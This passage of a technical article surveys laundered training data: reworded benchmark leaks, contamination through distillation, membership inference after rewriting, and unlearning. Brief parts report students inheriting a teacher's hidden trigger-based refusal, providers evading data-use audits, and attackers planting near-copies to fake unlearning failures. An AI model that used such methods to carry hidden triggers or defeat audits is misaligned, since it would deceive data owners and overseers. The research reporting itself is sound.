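| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

Rewording preserved most of the advantage of having seen the test. These models trained on little else and went through the MMLU questions 16 times, so the gains are larger than an accidental leak would produce. But reworded test questions do leak into training data. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a dataset that GPT-3.5 had generated, and the dataset's creators may not have known they were there.

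To find such items, Yang and colleagues searched for the training texts closest in meaning to each question, then asked a strong language model whether any of them rephrased the question. This works much better than matching words, but it costs more and requires access to the training data.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on the published training data of Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found an equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and of about 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried, including those of several AI companies, removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

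Many of them probably have nothing to do with the benchmark. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, and someone who writes that function independently hasn't laundered a test question. Whether the function was copied or written independently makes little difference to someone reading the score, because the model has practised the task either way. The purpose of the rule against training on test questions is to keep out their content, wherever it came from, even though it looks like a rule about sources.

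Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the effect of a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are equivalents of test questions. When they added reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at that rate, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions that the models hadn't been trained on. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve. The researchers had found no equivalents of MuSR questions in the real training data, so the experiment shows what such a leak could do but not that one had inflated Olmo's score.

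A teacher model can pass on test answers even when the student's data contains no version of the questions. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The student trained on medical exam questions from another dataset. Its loss combined the correct answers to those questions with the teacher's scores for each option:

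$$L_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}},$$

where *α* is the weight on imitating the teacher. The student was a version of BERT, an old language model, with only two layers. Without the contaminated teacher it scored 25.76% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. With it, the student reached 73.94%, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, which was then a leading reasoning model. Even with *α* at 0.1, it scored 48.5%.

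The resemblance between some of the medical questions and GPQA's can't explain much of the student's score, because the student still reached 69.16% when it trained on school reading-comprehension questions, which had almost nothing in common with the test. It had apparently copied the teacher's way of choosing between options, and with it what the teacher had learned about the answers.

This set-up was unusually favourable because the student had access to the teacher's scores for every option. Larger Llama students reached only 30 to 39%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested students trained only on the teacher's written output. Four students gained an average of 3.2 points from lists of numbers generated by a teacher that had been trained on GPQA, and 4.8 points from its answers to everyday requests.

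The evidence for numbers is weak. In a control experiment on one student, training on numbers from a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the contaminated teacher. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference is about three questions. The evidence for ordinary text is better. Training on the clean teacher's answers did not improve the student's score, while a student trained on the contaminated teacher's answers answered ten more questions correctly.

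In the same experiments, some hidden properties didn't pass through text. The researchers trained other teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on these teachers' text almost never learned this behavior, probably because the trigger hadn't appeared in the training data. But one student trained on the teacher's full probabilities refused 85.5% of triggered requests.

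Benchmarks also have a remedy that other restricted material lacks, because their creators can write new questions and keep them private. A publisher can't substitute an unseen novel to find out whether a model has learned from the original. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* took roughly this approach out of concern about indirect contamination. Its model improved by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two problem sets that might have leaked, and by 5.7 points on a private test that could not have. If leaked answers had caused the improvement, the gain on the private test should have been smaller.

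### What openly licensed corpora leave out

Compilers of openly licensed corpora must handle wrong licence labels as well as synthetic text. *Dynaword* (2025), which describes a continuously updated collection of datasets, notes that datasets with permissive licences often contain copyrighted content. Sometimes the licence covers only the packaging and annotations, so it doesn't give developers permission to use the texts themselves.

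Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) compiled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They use "license laundering" to mean the redistribution of a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, usually by someone who doesn't own the work. To avoid this, they accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. They also left out text generated by language models trained on unlicensed data, because the legal status of such text is unsettled.

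The first rule led them to reject YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts that *Dynaword* puts at 30 billion tokens. Many of those transcripts were presumably labelled correctly, but checking each uploader's right to grant a licence would have been impractical. The second rule is probably a bigger handicap. Nearly all capable models have trained on unlicensed text, so the rule excludes most of the synthetic data that other developers use to teach mathematics, coding and reasoning.

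Kandpal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on a carefully licensed corpus, and they performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size and similar computing budgets. Meta released those models in 2023, so the comparison shows that such a corpus can produce a useful model, but not a leading one. Openly licensed text is scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025), the largest openly licensed corpus in German, has about 155 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion for experimental models that they never meant to be competitive.

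Strict sourcing also can't exclude synthetic text that nobody has labelled as synthetic. If a blogger publishes a model's answers as her own work under an open licence, the licence looks valid and appears to come from the copyright holder. A compiler could avoid most such text by accepting only pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but would then lose everything people have written since.

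## Detecting a source after its text has been rewritten

If restricted text gets past a developer's filters, or the developer deliberately rewrites it, its owner may still be able to find traces of it in the trained model. Membership inference tests for this by comparing the model's loss on the owner's text with its loss on similar text that wasn't in the training data. A low loss on the owner's text isn't enough evidence by itself, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

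### Measuring how well a test works

Suppose a model has losses of 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.0 on four articles it was trained on, and losses of 2.2, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.1 on four similar articles it never saw. There are 16 ways to pair a training article with an unseen one, and the training article has the lower loss in 12 of them. That share, 0.75, is the area under the curve (AUC). A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

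AUC measures how well a test separates training texts from unseen ones overall, but anyone who plans to accuse a company also needs to know what share of training texts the test catches when it rarely flags unseen ones. With 100 texts of each kind, a tester could set the threshold so that only five unseen texts fall below it and are flagged. If 30 training texts also fall below it, the true-positive rate at 5% false positives is 30%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

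Both figures mean little if the two groups differ in some other way. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training text and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen text. A simple classifier that used only which words each article contained, without using the model, caught 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false positive rate. A membership test could therefore score well on this benchmark just by telling old articles from new ones.

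In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text that the model's developers had held back from training. A leading test still distinguished this text from the newer articles with an AUC of about 0.7. The model had seen neither group, so the test must have been detecting some other difference between them.

Tests of single texts do badly on pretraining data, the huge corpus on which a developer first trains a model, when the texts the model has and hasn't seen are properly matched. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that these tests barely beat guessing, partly because the model trains on so much text and sees each piece so few times. Wang and colleagues got matched groups by stopping partway through a model's training, which used a random order, and comparing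 text the model had already seen with text still to come. Across six tests on five Pythia models, the highest AUC was 0.513, which isn't significantly better than chance.

A test that uses more compute does somewhat better. It involves training many other models for comparison, some with the text and some without. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, showed that this test can work on pretrained models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

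### Testing a whole dataset

An author usually suspects that a company used a whole book or blog, not one paragraph. Dataset inference therefore combines weak evidence from many texts. Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between texts. For a single text that is almost useless, since it gives an AUC of about 0.53. But if the owner compares the average loss of *n* suspect texts with that of *n* unseen ones, the expected difference, measured in standard errors, is

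$$z = 0.1\sqrt{n/2}.$$

With 100 texts in each group, *z* is 0.7, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it is 2.2, which would happen by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time.

Maini and colleagues combined 52 membership scores in this way. They used half of the texts to learn which scores were informative and the other half for the final test. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, 1,000 texts were enough to recognise the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, a large public corpus, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts. The test produced no false positives when the researchers compared two groups of text the model hadn't been trained on.

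If the owner's suspect texts are slightly more predictable than the reference texts for reasons unrelated to training, a large sample will still make the difference statistically significant. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily this happens. They shuffled one blogger's posts, trained a model on some of them, and ran dataset inference on posts the model had never seen, using other unseen posts as the reference. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the suspect posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. An owner could also cause a false positive deliberately by supplying mismatched reference text.

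To fix this, they trained a generator on the author's writing and had it write new endings for the author's passages, to serve as the reference. One classifier then tried to tell real endings from generated ones by their words alone, while a second could also use the suspect model's scores. They counted the result as evidence that the suspect model had trained on the author's writing only if the second classifier did better than the first.

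This correctly cleared the blogger's unseen posts and gave the right answer for all 16 parts of the Pile that they tested, using a p-value threshold of 0.05. But four of the unseen datasets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so with the 0.1 threshold that Maini and colleagues had used, all four would have been wrongly identified as training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a problem that better reference text can't fix. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter. To learn how often a test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on the novels,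 someone would have to retrain the model in a world where Rowling had published the other version.

They recommend evidence that avoids this problem. For example, a newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in each article before publishing it. If the model assigns the real number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%, because nothing else on the web should depend on that number. The newspaper could also try to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Both methods are much sounder than comparing losses, but both depend on exact text, which rewriting changes. They also suggest watermarking the text before publication.

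### Wikipedia in a lyrical style

Li and colleagues tested how rewriting affects membership inference. They had GPT-4o rewrite 200 Wikipedia texts in a lyrical style with vivid imagery. They trained Llama-2 on half of the rewrites and kept the other half as unseen text. Then they tested the model with the original Wikipedia versions, as an owner unaware of the rewriting would.

| Test | AUC, trained on originals | AUC, trained on rewrites | Detection at 5% false positives, originals | Detection at 5% false positives, rewrites |
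|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.000 | 0.539 | 100% | 4% |
| Loss compared with another model's | 0.971 | 0.603 | 85% | 10% |
| Loss adjusted for how well the text compresses | 1.000 | 0.521 | 100% | 8% |
| Loss on the least likely tokens | 1.000 | 0.563 | 100% | 4% |
| Recall, which adds other text before the passage | 0.999 | 0.558 | 100% | 0% |

The simple loss test went from perfect to no better than guessing, because the model had learned sentences that the owner had never written and didn't know to try.

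Other styles hid the source less well. In a second set of experiments on Pythia, the average AUC of the five tests ranged from 0.525, when the training text imitated research articles, to 0.795, when it imitated business emails. Smoothing the transitions between sentences without adding information reduced the average AUC to 0.570, so a subtle rewrite can be enough to defeat the tests.

These figures describe tests of single texts. With 100 texts in each group, chance moves the AUC by about 0.04, so an AUC of 0.63, roughly the average for the loss test on Pythia, would be strong evidence about the dataset as a whole. But an owner would need about 300 texts in each group to distinguish the lyrical result of 0.539 from chance, assuming the effect stayed the same size.

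### Searching for the hidden style

If the model trained on lyrical versions, the owner should test it with lyrical versions. The difficulty is that the owner doesn't know which style the developer chose. Li and colleagues' method, Synthesis Data Reversion, searches for it in two stages:

1. A second language model rewrites opening sentences in each of 23 styles, such as lyrics, interviews and recipes. The suspect model continues them, and the five styles that it continues most confidently go on a shortlist. The second model then rewrites all of the owner's texts and all of the reference texts in each shortlisted style, and the owner keeps the style that best separates the two groups.
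2. The suspect model continues some openings in that style. The second model compares these continuations with its own rewrites and suggests a more detailed instruction, such as adding imagery. The owner keeps the new instruction if it separates the groups better, and repeats this up to about ten times.

The owner then runs an ordinary membership test on the rewritten texts. In the researchers' trials, a search cost about $7 to $39 and took two to 13 hours.

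The method recovered part of the signal. The table gives results for the loss test, averaged over ten rewriting instructions that matched none of the 23 styles.

| Model and text | AUC before search | AUC after search | Detection at 5% false positives, before | Detection at 5% false positives, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Pythia, general web text | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
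| Pythia, Hacker News | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Falcon, Wikipedia | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama-2, Wikipedia | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |

For the lyrical style on Pythia, the average AUC of the five tests rose from 0.540 to 0.692. With false positives limited to 1%, the loss test on Pythia and Wikipedia caught none of the training texts before the search and 6.9% after. The method also helped when a different model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. When people had rewritten rude sentences politely, the loss test improved from 0.687 to 0.751, but the Recall test got worse.

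The search often settled on the wrong style. When the developer had used news reports, the search returned a list of frequently asked questions, but the average AUC still rose from 0.793 to 0.904. Li and colleagues say they need only a style that separates the groups, not the original instruction. That's reasonable for detection, but an owner couldn't use the recovered style as evidence of what the developer did.

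### Whether the search could create its own evidence

A method that tries many styles and keeps the one that looks most incriminating could implicate an innocent developer. Li and colleagues also use the same 200 texts to choose the style and to measure the final result, which makes the result look better than it would on new texts.

A rough calculation suggests that luck can't explain most of the improvement. The method tries five shortlisted styles and ten refinements, 15 in total. If these tries were independent, the best of them would reach an AUC of about 0.57 on average with a model that had never seen the texts. The tries all use the same texts, so the real figure is probably lower. The Wikipedia results are well above 0.57, but the Hacker News result is closer. The method also rewrites both groups of texts in the same way, so a model's general familiarity with interviews should affect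 both equally.

Li and colleagues checked for false accusations by running the search on a Pythia model that had trained on neither the texts nor any rewrites of them. The texts came from Wikipedia and scientific papers. After the search, four tests on each dataset gave AUCs between 0.44 and 0.50. This is reassuring, but it's odd that all eight scores fell below 0.5, since choosing the best of several tries should push them slightly above it. The search may have been optimising a different measure of success.

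One model and two datasets are too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly implicate a developer. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 5% of the time, the researchers would need about 59 independent trials without a false positive. They could also easily fix the main weakness by choosing the style on half of the texts and testing it on the other half, as Maini and colleagues do when they choose their scores.

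### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The loss test was perfect before the rewriting because Li and colleagues had trained their model on the same 100 texts 30 times during fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. In pretraining, a model may see a text only once among billions of others. Wang and colleagues found almost no signal in that setting even without any rewriting, which leaves the search almost nothing to restore.

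The results are therefore most relevant when a developer trains repeatedly on a small, valuable collection, such as another model's answers or a publisher's archive. To detect the use of their work in a pretraining corpus, owners would need many more texts, or texts that appeared in the corpus many times. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show whether their method would help in either case.

### When the model saw a near-copy

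News agencies sell the same story to many papers, and websites copy one another, so a model may have trained on a near-copy of an article but not on the article itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using 200 groups of similar news stories. They set a test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen articles as training data. When the model had trained on a near-copy of an unseen article, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the error rate stayed close to 1%.

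Removing duplicates from the training data did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues ran a standard filter that removes texts with at least about 80% overlap, then retrained the model. The test was set to flag 5% of unseen articles, but it still flagged more than 90% of those that had less similar copies left in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that a company accused in court could discredit an auditor by pointing to errors like these.

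When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-copies with paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the originals, the test flagged only 10% of the absent articles, against an intended 5%. If the rule covers only the exact article, these are false accusations, though fairly few. If the rule also covers rewritten versions, the test misses nine cases in ten, which is close to what Li and colleagues found with lyrical Wikipedia. After a heavier round of fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' models showed clear traces of paraphrased text, so repetition matters here too.

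They conclude that a positive result can show that a model trained on an article or something very similar, but not which one. They recommend that auditors not name an exact source unless they can rule out near-copies. In laundering cases, this weaker finding may sometimes be enough, because an owner wants to catch versions of her work. But the model might have learned from a licensed copy, or from an earlier text that she had borrowed from.

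### What a result could prove in a dispute

An owner would first need access to the model's loss, but many commercial services return only text. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing the model's answers before and after further training on the suspect data, which requires permission to fine-tune the model. Maini and colleagues instead assume that a neutral arbiter, such as a law-enforcement agency, can obtain the loss.

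Even with access, a test of one rewritten text adds only modest evidence. In the table's best case for Pythia, the method detected 22.9% of training texts at a 5% false positive rate. If an owner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer used her text, a positive result would raise this to about 53%, and a negative one would lower it only to about 17%. These figures assume a well-matched reference group and no near-copies.

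A dataset-level test could be much more persuasive. The owner would need plenty of texts, a private reference set that matches them, and a rewriting style chosen before the final test. A strong positive result would be good evidence that the model was trained on the owner's work or something close to it. It wouldn't show who rewrote the text or whether the developer knew where it came from. In a copyright case, it might help prove access, but the owner would still have to show that someone copied protected expression.

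A null result doesn't rule out that the developer trained on the text. The model may have seen the text too few times, the owner may have tested too few passages, or the search may have missed the style. *Logit Laundering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a provider can also evade data-use audits at the output stage. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a null result as inconclusive.

A null result would be more informative if the auditor knew how often the test detects rewritten text in a comparable model. A developer could help measure this by training such a model on rewritten texts and letting the auditor look for them. But a developer willing to do that could simply open its training records, including the original files and any rewriting instructions. If the developer is less cooperative, the text owner's most realistic use of a positive result may be to persuade a court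 to order the release of those records.

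## Removing a source and removing what it taught: paraphrase and unlearning

Suppose an owner proves that a developer trained a model on her work, and a court orders the developer to remove the work from the model. Deleting the file from the training corpus is easy. Removing the work from the weights is harder, because no identifiable part of them holds it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that the only sure methods retrain the model, in whole or in part, without the document. This is often too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper ways to alter the finished weights.

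Two position papers from 2026 argue that unlearning researchers have not agreed on what they are trying to achieve. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish undoing the effect of particular documents (untraining) from removing what those documents taught (narrow unlearning). Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make almost the same distinction but would keep "machine unlearning" for untraining and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Both papers hold that a method can succeed at one task and fail at the other.

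### The retrained reference

Let *D* be the training corpus and *F* the forget set. Train(*D*∖*F*) is the model that the developer would have got by running the same training on everything except *F*. Untraining succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from that model. Because training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. If *U* is the model after untraining, a common definition requires that for every set *R* of possible models

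$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{Train}(D\setminus F) \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. The smaller *ε* and *δ* are, the harder it is to tell the models apart.

A model retrained without a document may still answer questions about it, because it learned the same facts elsewhere or can work them out. If the retrained model is the standard, a model that has been put through unlearning should answer those questions equally well. If it refuses or answers with nonsense, the unlearning has failed, even though the model seems to have forgotten more.

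The standard can also require a developer to give up a valuable capability. In *Position*, Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trained its model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model might stop reproducing those solutions but remain better at mathematics because of them. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that improvement, successful untraining has to remove it. For the distillation that Anthropic alleges, a full remedy would make MiniMax's model worse at coding by however much Claude's answers had helped, an amount nobody outside MiniMax could state.

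A developer who wants to avoid retraining won't have a retrained model to compare with. Yoon and colleagues argue that the difficulty of checking a goal doesn't change the goal. They suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining experiment or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. A saved copy works well if the documents arrived in a late round of fine-tuning, but it is much less useful if they were scattered through pretraining.

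Narrow unlearning needs a different reference. Let *F*<sub>full</sub> be every document in the corpus that teaches the fact or behaviour. The target is Train(*D*∖*F*<sub>full</sub>), although the developer can usually supply only some of these documents. If the forget set contains all of them, the two tasks are the same. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that there may be no sensible way to say which documents belong in *F*<sub>full</sub> for a very general ability, such as detecting edges in images.

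### One article and nine retellings

Suppose a food magazine reveals that a famous chef's tomato sauce contains anchovies, and nine blogs retell the story in their own words. A developer trains on all ten pages. The magazine then obtains an order to remove its article. If the developer could afford to retrain the model both ways, the results might look like this:

| | Trained on all ten pages | Retrained without the article | Retrained without any of the ten |
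|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming anchovies | 96% | 95% | 4% |
| Probability of reciting the article's first paragraph | 30% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The middle column shows the result of perfect untraining. The model can no longer recite the article because it learned the wording only from the magazine. It still names anchovies because nine other pages mention them. The article alone contributed one percentage point to that answer, while all ten pages together contributed 92. A method that made the model deny the anchovies would fail as untraining.

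Whether the magazine should be satisfied depends on what the order covers. If it covers only the wording, as copyright does, the middle column is about right. An order that protected the information itself would require the last column.

Bogen and colleagues discuss a similar case with images. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, did not train it on copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But Mickey still appeared in people's personal photographs in the training data, and the model can draw him when asked. Another model could likewise still draw Mickey even if every official picture were removed from its training data.

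Laundering makes the forget set harder to draw up. If the nine bloggers had worked from the magazine's article, and the rule covered rewritten versions, all ten pages would belong in the set. But the blogs might not mention the magazine, and a search for matching phrases would miss them. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers had identified only some of the corrupted training examples, and methods designed for untraining failed badly at removing the corruption as a whole. A developer who finds the original article but misses the retellings is in much the same position.

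### Copies and paraphrases left in the corpus

*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested how common measures of forgetting perform when copies of the deleted data remain. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 20 subject areas, treating the abstracts in each area as belonging to a different owner. They then retrained it without one owner's abstracts, which is perfect untraining by definition. In some versions, they first added exact copies or paraphrases of the deleted abstracts to the remaining data. They did the same with questions and answers from the TOFU benchmark.

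The table gives each measure's AUC for separating retained texts from deleted ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. ROUGE measures how much wording the model's output shares with the original. The truth ratio compares the probability of the correct answer with that of wrong ones. KnowMem scores the model's answers to questions about the text.

| Data and measure | No copies left | Paraphrases left | Exact copies left |
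|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ROUGE | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.510 |
| TOFU, truth ratio | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
| TOFU, watermark | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.926 |
| Abstracts, ROUGE | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.334 |
| Abstracts, KnowMem | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.492 |
| Abstracts, watermark | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 |

When exact copies stayed in the training data, ROUGE scores no longer identified the deleted texts, even though the model had never trained on the owner's deleted files. An owner who tested the model this way would conclude that the developer had ignored her request. Paraphrases made the truth ratio just as unreliable. Paraphrased abstracts had little effect on ROUGE, probably because Lu and colleagues had reworded them heavily, leaving much less wording in common with the originals.

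The watermark test remained reliable because each owner had marked her text with a different key before training. A copy from another owner carries that owner's key, so the test can identify whose text influenced the model even when the contents match, as a source-based rule requires. But the test works only if the owner marked her text in advance, and a good score doesn't mean that the model has forgotten what it learned from the text.

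Someone could also exploit leftover copies. *Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who adds copies of another person's data to a training set and later asks the developer to remove them. Because the original stays, the model behaves as before, and the attacker accuses the developer of lying. Ye and colleagues found that carefully made near-copies can get past deduplication software. They also conclude that retraining from scratch can fail to unlearn such data, which is true if the goal is to remove what the data taught. But the attacker's accusation is false, because retraining did remove the copies, which is all that untraining requires.

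A model's failure to forget a removed source is therefore poor evidence that its developer acted in bad faith. An honest developer who deleted the right file may be unable to prove it through the model's answers. Training records would be more convincing.

### The same question in different words

Paraphrased questions cause a separate problem after unlearning. The model may fail a question as the developer worded it in the unlearning procedure but answer the same question when it is reworded. In that case, the developer has suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

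TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a common test of removal. It contains 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 invented authors, whom a model can't have read about anywhere else. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set and then try to remove, say, ten authors while keeping the other 190. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that they can also train a reference model without the ten. TOFU's main measure, forget quality, tests statistically whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model follow the same distribution.

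However, in *Position*, Yoon and colleagues complain that several later studies used TOFU without the reference model and counted any failure to give the original answer as success. A model that refuses every question would do very well on that measure. Other benchmarks make the comparison only partly or not at all:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes, through forget quality |
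| MUSE | Memorised text, knowledge and privacy, among other things | For privacy, but not for memorised text or knowledge |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world | No |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | No |

The last two can still be good tests of suppression, but they can't show that a developer has complied with an order about particular documents.

Many removal methods build on gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on a text instead of lowering it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a variant that trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 finding that explains why models still produce paraphrases after either method. When the method makes one sentence less likely, some of the lost probability moves to other sentences with the same meaning.

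Raising the loss can also push it above that of the retrained reference. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), one such method raised a small model's loss on Korean text from about 3.5 to more than 30. A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5. The unlearned model therefore gave the correct Korean tokens far less probability than chance, and an auditor might recognise the forgotten material by its unnaturally high loss.

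Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested removal with wordings that were not used in training or unlearning. They tracked how much target knowledge and other knowledge survived as unlearning progressed. Their score would be 1 if only the target facts were lost, and 0.5 if everything faded at the same rate. When training had presented each fact in a single form, gradient ascent scored between 0.52 and 0.65. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target facts, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It scored slightly higher, at 0.54 to 0.69, but neither method came close to removing only the target facts.

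Newer methods try to reduce this damage. *OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025) alternates between two steps. It first raises the loss on the forget set, while penalising changes that would pull the model in the same direction as training on the retained data, and then repairs the model's performance on the retained data. Asif and Amiri report that it balances forgetting and retained performance better than earlier methods in both language and vision tests. But it still tries to maximise the loss on the forget set, whereas untraining aims for the loss that a retrained model would have.

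### Relearning

A stricter test is to fine-tune the model briefly after the removal and see whether the knowledge returns. If the model relearns it much faster than a model that never had it, some of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

Fine-tuning can restore removed material even when the fine-tuning text doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers removed a passage of a Harry Potter novel from a model, then fine-tuned the model on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage. Most people explained such results by the topic that the fine-tuning text and the removed text shared.

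Yoon and colleagues tested that explanation on TOFU. They removed ten authors from a version of Llama-2 and checked whether it could still give the authors' full names. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

- Questions about the same authors that did not ask for their names, such as where an author was born.
- Questions that asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model was allowed to remember.

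The second set shared no authors with the removed material, but its questions had the same form. By a measure based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, they were about twice as similar to the target questions as those in the first set (0.45 against 0.23). Training on them also brought back far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while a few steps on the similarly worded questions restored the names.

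SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set while keeping its other answers close to the originals, suppressed the names earliest. But fine-tuning on similarly worded questions then restored them completely. NPO suppressed the names more slowly and was less vulnerable than SCRUB. Training the model to refuse, a standard safety technique, was far more vulnerable than the unlearning methods.

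To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the template more than on the name. The model had mostly stopped answering that kind of question, so training it on questions about other authors made it answer them again and also brought back the old names. A developer could therefore restore deleted information by accident, using only data it is entitled to use.

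The effect may be weaker for ordinary prose, because TOFU's questions about names are unusually uniform. Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark that had seemed to show the importance of topic, and found its comparison unfair because the data on more relevant topics had often received more training steps. With equal steps most of the advantage disappeared, and in one case meaningless filler text restored about as much as text on the topic. This weakens the explanation based on topic but offers little direct support for syntax, because the sets in that case differed so little in form.

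Their remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning. GPT-4o rewrote each question in varied forms, which reduced the questions' similarity to the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the varied questions, the names did not return at any point in the relearning test. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retained authors, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. The lower score illustrates that gradient ascent can appear to work partly by badly damaging the model.

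### When paraphrases make removal easier

Wu and colleagues found that a fact learned in several forms can be easier to remove than a fact learned in one. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies, presenting each fact either in one sentence or in three paraphrases, and then applied the same removal methods to both groups. The models trained on paraphrases did as well or better in 39 of 48 comparisons that used the training sentences, and in 44 of 48 that used new wordings.

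The effect is smaller than those counts suggest. The 48 comparisons come from 24 experiments, each scored in two ways. Averaged over the 24 experiments, the score on new wordings rose from about 0.605 to 0.635, on the scale where 0.5 means that target facts and other facts fade together. Still, the direction of the effect was fairly consistent across three models and two datasets.

One possible reason is that a model learns a fact better from several wordings than from one sentence, where it mostly learns the sentence itself. Before any unlearning, the Llama-2 model trained on paraphrased biographies gave the correct answer to a newly worded prompt an average probability of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for the model trained on single sentences. If the different wordings draw on the same stored fact, weakening it through one wording may weaken it for the others.

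This result doesn't contradict the example of the nine retellings. Wu and colleagues wanted to remove known facts, regardless of their source, which is narrow unlearning. In the anchovy example, the order names one article, and a model retrained without that article would still learn the fact from the blogs.

Varying the wording of the forget set also helped in their experiments, which fits the results of Yoon and colleagues on relearning. The average score across all the models was about 0.60 when the forget set repeated the training sentences, 0.61 when it used one new paraphrase of each fact, and 0.64 when it used several.

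The hardest case was removing one fact from a longer biography. If a model had learned a woman's birthplace, job and family from the same paragraph, removing only her birthplace usually damaged the other facts at about the same rate. Scores improved when the researchers removed everything about a person, or when they had written each fact as a separate sentence in the training text. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers prepare their data this way. This might be practical for a small set of customer records, but a developer can't rewrite all the text collected from the web to prepare for future removal requests.

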